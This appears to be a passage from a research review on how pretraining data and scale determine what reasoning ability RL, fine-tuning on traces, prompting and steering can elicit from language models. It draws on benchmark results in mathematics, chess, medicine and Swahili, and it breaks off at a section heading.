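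The retest casts some doubt on the earlier evidence that RL could bring out more of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's ability. Li, Zou and Liu trained the model with RL on 1,389 problems, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 20.7% to 30.7%. On AIME 2025 its score fell slightly, from 8.7% to 7.8%. But RL doubled the model's score on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, from 17.3% to 34.9%. Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that the base model had memorised those problems, so not all of the improvement was recall.

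Memorised problems may have widened the difference between the two 32B models, but they can hardly account for most of it. Ye and colleagues compared the models only on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and the 2024 contest was less likely to be in the older model's training data. However, soon after AIME 2025 took place, Ye and colleagues reported that their trained Qwen2.5 model scored 44.6% on it. That is more than four times Qwen1.5's score on AIME 2024, which was the easier contest according to the retest.

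No one has run such a check on the Countdown traces. Ren and colleagues tested mathematics only on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and the model that improved most, Qwen3-14B-Base, could complete a third of the AIME 2024 problems from memory. Practice in searching and checking might have helped it reach answers it partly remembered. Testing the same trained models on AIME 2025 would show how much of the 27-point gain depends on partly remembered answers.

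## How much pretraining does a model need first?

How much pretraining a model needs depends heavily on the task. A 1B model began to benefit from RL on grade-school mathematics after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. But 8B models with a trillion tokens of pretraining could barely combine two stated facts unless they wrote down the step between them.

Researchers can test how much pretraining a model needs by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in pretraining, and giving each the same post-training. Comparing finished models, such as Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, cannot measure this because they differ in several ways at once. Most checkpoint studies use RL, which takes far more compute than training on a few hundred traces, so they are only indirect evidence about how much pretraining a model needs to learn from so few traces. A checkpoint that improves with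 long RL may still need more pretraining before a few hundred traces are enough. RL may also fail to improve a checkpoint that never finds a correct answer to reward, even if that checkpoint could learn from worked solutions.

### RL on early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1B model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics. They took checkpoints along the way and trained each with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL until the scores stopped improving.

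After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt, and RL raised this to about 18%. A common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, puts the most efficient amount of pretraining for this model at 20 billion tokens, five times as much. The checkpoints had eight worked examples in the prompt before RL to show them the expected format, so learning the format probably explains less of this gain than it does in many other studies of base models.

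However, between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RL failed with some random seeds, and the 18% comes from a run that succeeded. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as in a successful run, but the GSM8K score hardly changed and pass@32 fell. On held-out problems, that run's reward reached only 10%, the partial credit for a correctly formatted answer. By 10 billion tokens these failures had disappeared, and RL alone gave about the same single-attempt score as SFT followed by RL.

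Bansal and colleagues tested whether more attempts per problem help weak checkpoints. To imitate an early checkpoint, they trained a 1B model on problems it rarely solved. It reached about the same final accuracy with 5 attempts per problem as with 64.

RL on the checkpoints also raised pass@32, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it already solved fairly often. This doesn't prove that RL taught new abilities, because it may have strengthened solutions that the model previously found less than once in 32 attempts. When SFT came first, RL still raised the single-attempt score but slightly lowered pass@32.

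The RL settings also allowed ten passes through about 80,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or roughly 26 million attempts. If attempts averaged 150 tokens, the model would have generated about 4 billion tokens, as many as the earliest successful checkpoint was pretrained on. The result shows that RL can work on a very early checkpoint, but not that a few traces would work on the same one.

### A higher starting score or a larger gain

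RL was less effective on MATH, the harder benchmark. It improved the checkpoints, but performed worse than SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues also trained a 4B model on the same 50 billion tokens, and another 1B model with an additional 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text.

The larger model scored higher both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. For example, if RL takes one model from 5% to 15% and another from 20% to 30%, it adds 10 points to each. A threshold concerns this gain, although someone choosing a model cares most about the final score.

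The additional mathematics text substantially increased the gain. It raised pretraining compute by only 20%, while the larger model took four times as much.

But the comparison favours the extra text in two ways. The 4B model was trained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the original 1B model, so it was further from fully trained. The extra text also included more than a billion tokens of solutions to problems in the style of MATH, the test benchmark. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of closely matched pretraining data than for the value of pretraining in general.

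It also seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' results, in which larger Qwen3 models gained far more on AIME 2024 than smaller ones did from the same long traces, even when their starting scores were similar. The Qwen3 models were mostly larger, had much more pretraining and learned from another model's solutions. Size may matter more for learning from long demonstrations than for RL on shorter problems, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

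### Predicting the result from pretraining loss

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for a formula that predicts the score after RL. They used chess because it let them repeat the whole training process with little compute. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them with SFT on 33,000 chess puzzles with reasoning traces. These traces listed possible continuations in chess notation, without words. In the final RL stage, a model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

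The formula comes from 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters. It gives the share of fairly hard puzzles that a model solves in one attempt:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here L is the pretraining loss on games kept out of training, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on RL. At C = 10²⁰ the second term is zero, and the score depends only on the loss:

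f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

A loss of 0.6 gives a score of about 9%, and a loss of 0.5 gives about 24%. The function g is the number of points gained each time RL compute increases tenfold. It rises with the logarithms of both pretraining tokens and parameters, but more with tokens. Ten times as many tokens add roughly 1.7 points to g, while ten times as many parameters add between about 0.4 and 1.4, depending on which runs the fit includes. Bansal and colleagues also found that data did more than size to make RL effective.

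To check the formula, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The typical error was about 1 point when they supplied the measured loss, and about 2 points when they had to predict the loss too. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, the error on them was nearly 5 points, so the formula is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it.

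The fitted curve has no built-in threshold. The part of the score above a floor of about 3% doubles each time the loss falls by 0.054. The threshold therefore depends on the lowest score considered useful, and is at a loss of about 0.59 for a score of 10% or 0.52 for 20%. The curve is steep enough that improvement can seem to start suddenly when there are only a few widely spaced checkpoints.

This differs from the 2024 study of emergent abilities, which did not concern RL and proposed a loss threshold for multiple-choice benchmarks. Both treat loss as more important than parameter count, but only the older proposal includes a definite starting point.

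The SFT stage in the chess experiments is closer to training on traces, although 33,000 examples are far too many to count as cheap elicitation. At each model size, checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher after the same SFT. At 200 and 680 million parameters, training with traces gave a higher pass@16 than training on answers alone. This resembles the finding that larger language models benefit more from long traces. But Shen and colleagues omitted an adjustment that helps models handle longer texts than they saw in pretraining, and adding it helped the smaller models most, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from this omission.

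After SFT, RL improved single-attempt scores much more than pass@16, which hardly changed in the larger models. More pretraining was often a better way to raise pass@16. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that RL after SFT no longer widens the range of problems a model can solve. Even for single-attempt scores, most of the total compute should go to pretraining under Shen and colleagues' formula. The best share of compute for RL rises from about 20% with a 50-million-parameter model to 28% with a 680-million-parameter one.

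Shen and colleagues then repeated the test in mathematics. They pretrained a 1B language model on up to 200 billion tokens, took 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onwards, and gave each the same SFT and RL. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. Because all the checkpoints came from one model, loss and token count changed together, and their effects cannot be separated. The SFT used about 860,000 worked solutions, so the results are weak evidence of how a checkpoint would respond to a few hundred.

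### Skills that appear late

Some simple skills seem to need far more pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens and tested them on questions about birth years. When the prompt stated five people's birth years and asked for one of them, the models trained on 1 trillion tokens answered at least 99% of the questions correctly.

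The harder version takes two steps. The prompt gives three people's birth years and then links three other people to them, for example by stating that Maria was born in the same year as Tom. The model must then give Maria's year. Guessing among the three stated years is right 33% of the time. The 8B models with the standard Transformer architecture scored about 50%, and all the smaller models stayed within 5 points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the 8B models' advantage.

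The prompt contains every fact needed, so the models did not fail for lack of knowledge. But Allen-Zhu tested finished base models rather than a series of checkpoints, so the results cannot show when the skill began to develop. The 1.3B and 3B models with the same number of pretraining tokens did not show the skill, so size also mattered.

The test measures latent reasoning, in which the model takes both steps internally before it writes the answer. If the model first writes that Maria shares Tom's birth year, the problem becomes two simple look-ups, which models do almost perfectly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models showed a similar contrast with facts learned in fine-tuning. They combined the facts accurately when they wrote out their reasoning, but were at chance when they had to answer directly.

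Weak latent reasoning therefore does not necessarily prevent a model from learning long chains of thought, but it may make them less efficient. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that takes two steps internally for each one it writes could, in principle, reason twice as far in an answer of the same length.

### Can a small update add a missing skill?

Allen-Zhu argues that a base model should already have the basic skills that post-training builds on. One piece of evidence comes from an earlier study in the same series, *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), which tested whether models could learn to correct mistakes after pretraining.

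The models worked on artificial word problems with simple arithmetic, calculating one quantity at a time. Their usual mistake was to start on a quantity before calculating the values it depended on. Some training solutions included such false starts, each followed by a marker cancelling it and then a correct step. The table gives average accuracy over several sets of problems, some longer than any in training.

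| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on solutions without mistakes | 91.8 |
| The same, then LoRA on solutions with corrections | 85.2 to 92.9 |
| The same, then full fine-tuning on solutions with corrections, for as many tokens as pretraining | 96.9 |
| Pretraining on solutions with corrections | 96.2 |

Easy problems raise all these averages. On the hardest problems in one set, pretraining with corrections raised accuracy from 78% to 92%, while the best LoRA runs reached only about 79%. Full fine-tuning taught the skill, but it took as much training as the original pretraining.

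Recognising mistakes was much easier than correcting them. Even in models trained only on correct solutions, a simple detector could use the activations to determine with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. Using such a detector to send a model back after a mistake raised accuracy on the same hard problems by only about 2 points.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that a rank-1 LoRA gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct most of the benefit of full fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The most likely explanation is that Qwen's pretraining text contained many corrections, while the pretraining data in the artificial experiment contained none. The LoRAs also differed. Ward and colleagues adapted all seven matrices in every layer, whereas the error-correction study adapted only the embeddings and two of the matrices used for attention, which lets a model use information from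 earlier tokens. Small updates may therefore fail to teach a model an entirely new skill but still work well when its pretraining included some examples of that skill.

Two-step reasoning is a counterexample to a general rule that post-training cannot supply a missing skill. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave two-step questions to three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models could combine two relevant facts, but they guessed when the prompt also contained unrelated pairs of facts. They learned to ignore the unrelated pairs after very few steps of fine-tuning. One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, had about 15 times as much pretraining as Allen-Zhu's 8B models, but it still needed this fine-tuning to answer reliably.

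Guo and colleagues also trained a three-layer model on an artificial version of the task to see how the skill develops. At first the model learned which names could be final answers and guessed among them. After about 800 training steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. By then, one layer found the intermediate name and the next used it to look up the answer. A single skill can thus have a sharp threshold even if scores on a broad benchmark rise smoothly, because the benchmark may depend on many skills that develop at different times.

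### The threshold depends on the task

The early start on GSM8K and the late start on latent reasoning are compatible if each task has its own threshold. A model can write down every step of a GSM8K problem, and Bansal and colleagues' model also had a math-rich pretraining mixture and extensive RL training. Allen-Zhu's models had no post-training and had to answer immediately. The standards of success also differed, since an 18% score on GSM8K is a clear gain but far from the reliable performance Allen-Zhu looked for.

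In Bansal and colleagues' study, the same checkpoints responded better to RL on GSM8K than on MATH, which is the clearest evidence that the task matters. The content of pretraining matters too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, on artificial problems, RL reliably extended reasoning to new contexts only when the model had some exposure to those contexts in pretraining.

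Overall loss can rank checkpoints of similar models with the same kind of pretraining data, as in the chess experiments, but it is a poor guide to particular skills across different architectures. Allen-Zhu compared standard Transformers with linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. At 8B, every linear model predicted Wikipedia text better than the standard Transformer. Yet with 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, the linear models recalled a stated birth year 95% to 98% of the time, compared with at least 99.5% for the Transformers. Bansal and colleagues suggest a more direct measure, the checkpoint's own pass@k on the task, which generally rose with its score after RL.

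## What happens in domains the model knows little about?

A few reasoning traces can help a model even in a domain it knows poorly, but they stop helping when an answer depends on a fact the model never learned. Longer reasoning can repair a faulty derivation, because the model can redo the steps and compare the results, but it cannot recover a date or an anatomical detail missing from pretraining. Missing procedures are easier to teach than missing facts, sometimes with a few thousand practice problems.

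### Facts and procedures

Suppose that a question requires three independent facts, and that a model knows each of them with probability 0.7. If it reasons perfectly and never guesses, its chance of a correct answer is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34%. Better reasoning can raise the model's score only up to that figure. A model that makes a reasoning error on half of the questions for which it has the facts scores 17%, so perfect elicitation would double its score and then stop helping.

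Repeated attempts don't help when a fact is missing, so the model's pass@10 is still 34%. If it had instead learned every fact but recalled each one in only 70% of attempts, its pass@10 would be more than 98% (1 − 0.657^10).

Facts are also easier for pretraining to miss, because fewer documents teach each one. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly 5 million pretraining documents affected the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations. They used influence functions, which approximate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training, because retraining a model without each document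 would take far too much compute.

A document that influenced one slope calculation usually influenced others with different numbers, and many of the top documents showed how to do such a calculation with a formula or code. Factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was elsewhere in the sample.

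This suggests that a model trained on little text about a subject will lack specific facts before it lacks general procedures. But the reasoning tasks were very simple, and Ruis and colleagues showed that the same documents contribute to many questions only within one kind of calculation, not across subjects.

### Thinking for longer about facts

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models factual questions, gave them no access to outside sources, and varied how long they thought. For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently as they thought longer. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did improve at first, mainly because the smallest token budgets had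 cut their reasoning short.

Longer thinking sometimes led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 25% more of the questions wrongly when it thought for longest, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, it first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and expressed fair confidence in the date, which was wrong.

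Zhao and colleagues also give a formal argument. Take a fact that a model cannot work out from anything else, with m equally likely answers, and let I be the information, in bits, that the trained model holds about the right one. A procedure that only queries the model cannot end up with more information than that, so

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

For a birthday with 365 possible dates, log₂ m is about 8.5. If the model has no information about the date, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%, however long the model thinks. (The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.)

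The bound does not cover facts that a model can derive. A model that cannot recall a geometry formula may be able to derive it, which probably helps explain why long reasoning improves performance in mathematics so much. The bound also does not apply directly to fine-tuning, because training on traces adds whatever facts the traces contain, though a thousand traces can cover only a small part of a subject like medicine.

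*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test of 16 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks for 14 of the models and on knowledge benchmarks for 9. Only the change in reasoning scores was statistically significant. Within model families, knowledge scores also rose more steadily with size than reasoning scores. Larger models may therefore do better in unfamiliar domains partly because they have stored more facts, although the models also differed in architecture and training data.

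### How much exposure is enough?

With ordinary pretraining text, it is hard to tell what a model has already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. The same chain of calculations could appear as a story about animals in zoos or about teachers in schools.

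Most of the pretraining data consisted of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems had only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Each model then received the same RL on about 200,000 problems of all lengths, half about zoos and half about schools. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

RL failed to extend the models' skills to school problems when exposure was 0% or 0.1%. With 1% or more, the models learned to solve school problems of up to 20 operations, although they had seen only the simplest kind in pretraining. They had already learned the longer procedures from the zoo problems, but they needed some familiarity from pretraining with the words and basic relations of the school stories.

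The share of school problems needed in pretraining depends on which ones are included. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when they covered all lengths, and even RL on zoo problems alone then substantially improved performance on school problems. When school problems made up 1% of pretraining but all had only two operations, the RL data also had to include some school problems. Transfer was minimal when they made up 0% or 1% of the RL data, but at about 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points.

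These percentages are a poor guide to real domains. In this experiment, 1% of pretraining was about 100 million tokens, but it would be 180 billion for Qwen2.5-7B, which was pretrained on 18 trillion. Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of pretraining tokens fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether a model needs a certain share of its data or a certain number of tokens.

Mid-training is an obvious place to add missing exposure, but it was tested on longer problems, not on new stories. The experiments divided a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training on problems slightly longer than those in pretraining. On the longest problems, a mixture of the two beat RL alone by 10.8%. Giving mid-training a large share of the compute worked best for problems about as long as those in the additional training, while still longer problems benefited from more RL. Mid-training can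 evidently prepare a model for RL, but whether it can introduce a new domain so late is still unknown in this setting.

### Medical traces

Medicine is a useful test because many questions depend on facts that a model cannot derive. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied *s1*'s method to medical questions. They started with 196,000 questions, dropped those that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or its 32B version answered correctly, and had DeepSeek R1 write reasoning traces for the rest. About 23,000 traces reached the right answer, and they chose 1,000 of these to cover many specialities. The average in the table covers ten medical tests. MedQA contains questions from the US medical licensing exam, and MedXpertQA is a much harder set. The untrained models were prompted to reason step by step.

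| Instruction-tuned model | Medical traces | Average (%) | MedQA (%) | MedXpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 53.4 | 64.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 57.8 | 71.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23,000 | 60.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 61.0 | 74.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 68.2 | 83.5 | 25.5 |

A thousand traces helped at both sizes, so medicine is not simply below the threshold for these models. The larger model gained more, as in mathematics, but the number of traces seems to matter more in medicine. When Muennighoff and colleagues went from 1,000 traces to 59,000, their scores hardly changed, whereas the additional medical traces gave the 7B model more than half as much again as the first thousand had. Each added trace gave the correct answer to a question that both Qwen models had missed, so the larger set may have taught facts as well as reasoning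 habits. It also gave the model more practice, and the experiment does not separate the effect of practice from that of new facts.

In one example, the answer depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid. The 7B model trained on 1,000 traces lacked this fact, reasoned longest, and answered wrongly. The 7B model trained on 23,000 traces and the 32B model both had it and answered correctly after brief reasoning.

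Accuracy levelled off at about 4,000 thinking tokens, and adding "Wait" to prolong the reasoning hardly helped. In a question about a girl with fused kidneys, the model first gave the correct artery, but when Huang and colleagues made it continue, it generated false claims about the anatomy and changed its answer.

Prior training in long reasoning can even coincide with worse results. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a 7B model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces, mostly about mathematics and code. After the same medical SFT, the base model averaged 52.8% over five medical benchmarks and DeepSeek's model averaged 38.1%. RL on medical questions then raised the base model's average to 60.0% and lowered the other's to 31.5%.

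The study also used GPT-4o to check the factual claims in each reasoning step against medical textbooks. After SFT, 63% of the base model's steps agreed with the textbooks, compared with 56% for DeepSeek's model. However, DeepSeek had built its model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the two also differed in pretraining. DeepSeek's model may have started with less medical knowledge or lost some of it, so the comparison does not show that learning to reason at length caused the lower agreement.

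Some knowledge that a model seems to lack may only need eliciting. Medical SFT raised the base model's share of correct steps from 50% to 63%, and RL without SFT raised it to 60%. Rewards for final answers supply few new facts, so RL probably helped mainly by making the model drop false or irrelevant claims.

### Science questions and logic puzzles

The best evidence against a strict knowledge limit is that mathematics training often improves science scores. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on long mathematics traces raised a 14B model's score on GPQA Diamond by more than 20 points. The traces contained little biology or chemistry, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed but not used it.

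Such gains don't rule out a limit, because a model can improve a great deal before it reaches one. GPQA also includes physics and chemistry questions that involve calculation, and its multiple-choice format lets a model rule out options without knowing the answer. However, Phi-4-Mini's score on the same benchmark fell.

Gains from RL transferred much less to less familiar kinds of problem. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) introduced Guru, a collection of RL problems from six domains. They trained 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program does mostly improved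 only when the training problems came from the same domain.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less of these last three domains in pretraining, but they did not measure this. Difficulty may be part of the explanation, because training in other domains also raised scores on AIME 2024 much less than on easier mathematics tests.

The contrast is extreme in Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, which other researchers trained from the same base model with RL focused on mathematics. It scored 55.7% on GPQA Diamond, above the 50.6% of a 32B model trained on all six Guru domains. But on Zebra Puzzle, where a solver fills in a grid from clues, it scored 0.5%, compared with 45.2% for the Guru model. The test gives partial credit, so such a low score suggests that Open-Reasoner-Zero often failed to give its answer in the required form.

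The clues in a Zebra puzzle contain all the facts a solver needs, so the model lacks a procedure or an answer format. The Guru models solved Zebra puzzles that the base models failed to solve in many attempts, which is evidence that RL taught them more than a format. RL suits this kind of gap because a model can find a procedure by trial and error and reuse it on other puzzles. A model can also earn a reward by guessing a fact correctly, but then it learns only that fact.

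### Low-resource languages

Translating a mathematics problem leaves the mathematics unchanged, so languages with little pretraining text make a fairly clean test. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces. That is too many traces to count as cheap elicitation, but the results show how much of the learned reasoning carries over to other languages. The table gives the models' scores on MATH-500.

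| Base model | English questions and reasoning (%) | Swahili questions, English reasoning (%) | Swahili questions and reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2 | 45.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.6 | 71.4 | 21.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.6 | 67.0 | 40.4 |

Qwen2.5's pretraining covered 29 languages, Qwen3's 119 and Gemma 3's more than 140. Gemma was the weakest of the four models in English but by far the best at reasoning in Swahili. It was also the largest, though size alone is unlikely to explain the result. Barua and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models from 1.5B to 32B, all trained on the same 800,000 traces. The models' AIME scores when reasoning in Swahili, Telugu or Marathi stayed near zero at every size.

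The language of the reasoning, as well as its content, contributes to the difficulty. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models usually answered more accurately when given Swahili or Telugu reasoning translated into English than when given the original.

In a larger experiment, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, 2026) showed that training can remove most of the gap. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10 billion tokens each and averaged each copy's scores over five benchmarks in Swahili. The copy trained only in English scored 38.0%. A copy trained on Swahili questions, reasoning and answers scored 67.0%, and one trained on Swahili questions and answers with English reasoning scored 70.5%.

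Most of the original deficit therefore came from handling Swahili questions and answers. Reasoning in Swahili lowered scores by only another 3.5 points on average, but by 12 points on AIME problems, which need the longest reasoning.

The training data for each language was about 2,000 times as long as the 1,000 traces in *s1*. After training on about 100 million tokens, the models trained to reason in Swahili still scored about 18 points lower than those trained in French, German, Spanish or Chinese. After 10 billion tokens, the gap was 7 points.

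Lasbordes and colleagues also replaced some middle layers of the Swahili model with the corresponding layers from the English model. Without further training, the combined model scored 69.1%, which closed 60% of the remaining gap, and it still reasoned in Swahili. The middle layers apparently hold reasoning skills that work in several languages, while the outer layers deal more with the language itself.

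### Retrieval and further pretraining

Retrieval, which lets a model search for documents while it works, can supply facts the model never learned. In the three-fact example, suppose a search finds each missing fact 80% of the time. The model then has each fact with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and its highest possible score rises from 34% to 83%.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information. With search, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved the share of wrong answers. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers became more common.

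But retrieval requires the model to detect that it lacks a fact, search for the right thing and interpret what it finds. GPT-5 mini was already a strong reasoning model, so a small model trained on a few hundred traces may not search as well. Retrieval also adds time and compute to every question, and it helps little with a logic puzzle that already includes every fact needed.

Further pretraining puts the knowledge into the model's weights, but it takes a lot of text. Yang needed 455 million tokens to teach a model the contents of 265 documents moderately well, or about 1.7 million tokens per document. The added knowledge also does not guarantee better reasoning. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier projects that continued pretraining on medical text improved recall but had limited gains on reasoning-heavy questions.

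Specialised pretraining can also damage other abilities. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on more than a trillion extra tokens of English and Chinese mathematics text. After the same fine-tuning on English traces, it scored 21.2% on MATH-500 when reasoning in French, while the general model scored 67.2%. When reasoning in Chinese, it scored 39.8% compared with the general model's 76.2%, even though the extra text included Chinese.

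The better remedy depends on what the model is missing. Retrieval suits rare or changing facts, because each one matters for only a few questions. The large one-off effort of training is easier to justify for a missing language, because the model uses the language in every sentence.

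## Do prompts and steering stop working at the same point?

Prompts, steering and training on traces each have different limits. A fixed two-token opening greatly improved a 3B model's mathematics and steering improved a 0.5B model's, but both methods failed on an 8B Llama model. Neither method changes the weights, so neither can add a missing skill. But a prompt can also fail on a model that has the skill if training never linked the prompt's words to that skill.

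### Step-by-step prompting

Step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompts include a few worked examples with their intermediate steps, or just an instruction to think step by step. Wei and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and it helped only models that were large for the time.

Even then, size was not the whole explanation. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and instruction tuning. On 800 GSM8K problems, it scored 15.4% when the examples in the prompt gave only answers and 48.5% when they included reasoning steps. The original GPT-3, equally large but without instruction tuning, gained little from the steps in preliminary tests.

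Wang, Min and colleagues then replaced the reasoning in the examples with invalid reasoning. In one problem, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35. The false solution subtracted 32 from 42 and later used an unexplained 6. With such examples the model still scored 39.5%, keeping 73% of the gain. When the steps concerned unrelated objects and numbers, it scored 11.0%, worse than with no steps. They concluded that the model had acquired much of its reasoning ability in pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed it what form an answer should take. Fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers works for a similar reason.

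Later estimates of the threshold were much lower. In February 2025, Hsiao and colleagues estimated one at about 1.6 billion parameters. Such estimates go out of date quickly because they depend on the models' training data, which changes from year to year. Developers now add worked solutions and reasoning traces to pretraining, so a small recent model may have been trained on far more reasoning than a huge one from 2022. Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, a base model whose last pretraining stage included reasoning traces, scores 68.0% on GSM8K with a suitable two-token opening. An older model 58 times its size scores 48.5%, though SmolLM3-3B may also have been trained on more problems like those in the test.

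### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report the SmolLM3 result in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer (the "token cue") and let the model write the rest.

To find a cue, they listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write. After each one, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, then chose the opening whose final answers agreed with one another most, which requires no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the cue was a paragraph break followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" followed by a comma. The table gives scores with and without the chosen cue.

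| Base model | MATH-500 (%) | MATH-500 pass@16 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 82.1 | 0.4 → 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 → 65.6 | 85.8 → 91.9 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.2 → 77.9 | 94.0 → 95.4 | 12.0 → 23.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 → 86.6 | 93.6 → 96.5 | 10.1 → 30.0 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8 → 85.2 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 32.3 → 42.8 |

All five models improved on MATH-500, and the smallest gained more than the largest. The 3B model stayed near zero on AIME 2024. Pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models, so the cue mostly made them more reliable at problems they could already solve.

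The cue raised Olmo-3-7B's score slightly above the 75.0% of a version trained with RL. RL had mostly changed the start of the answer. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued openings written by the RL model, but the RL model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings.

Part of the gain comes from getting the model to reason before it answers. In one problem, 834 students, two thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find the school's total enrollment. When the fixed opening was "Answer", Olmo-3-7B gave 1,002 and stopped after five tokens. With "Okay", it worked through the problem in 335 tokens and got 1,251. But longer answers don't guarantee a higher score, since some other openings produced answers twice as long as those from "Okay" and scored lower than no cue.

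The gain at 3B also depends on the prompt. When the prompt already contained four worked examples, the cue did not change SmolLM3's MATH-500 score of 38%, while the Olmo and Qwen3 models still gained 16 to 43 points. For SmolLM3, the cue may have much the same effect as the examples.

Size cannot explain which models respond, because two other models about the size of Olmo-3-7B barely did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out solutions without being asked, rose from 63.3% to 66.1% at best. Llama-3.1-8B usually gave no final answer, and no opening raised its score above 2%. With worked examples it scored 18.7%, and every cue tested lowered that score.

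Timing also matters. In one test, Olmo-3-7B scored about 70% when "Okay" began the first or second paragraph of its answer. When the word began a later paragraph, the model scored 23% to 30%, below the 38% it scored without the word.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue

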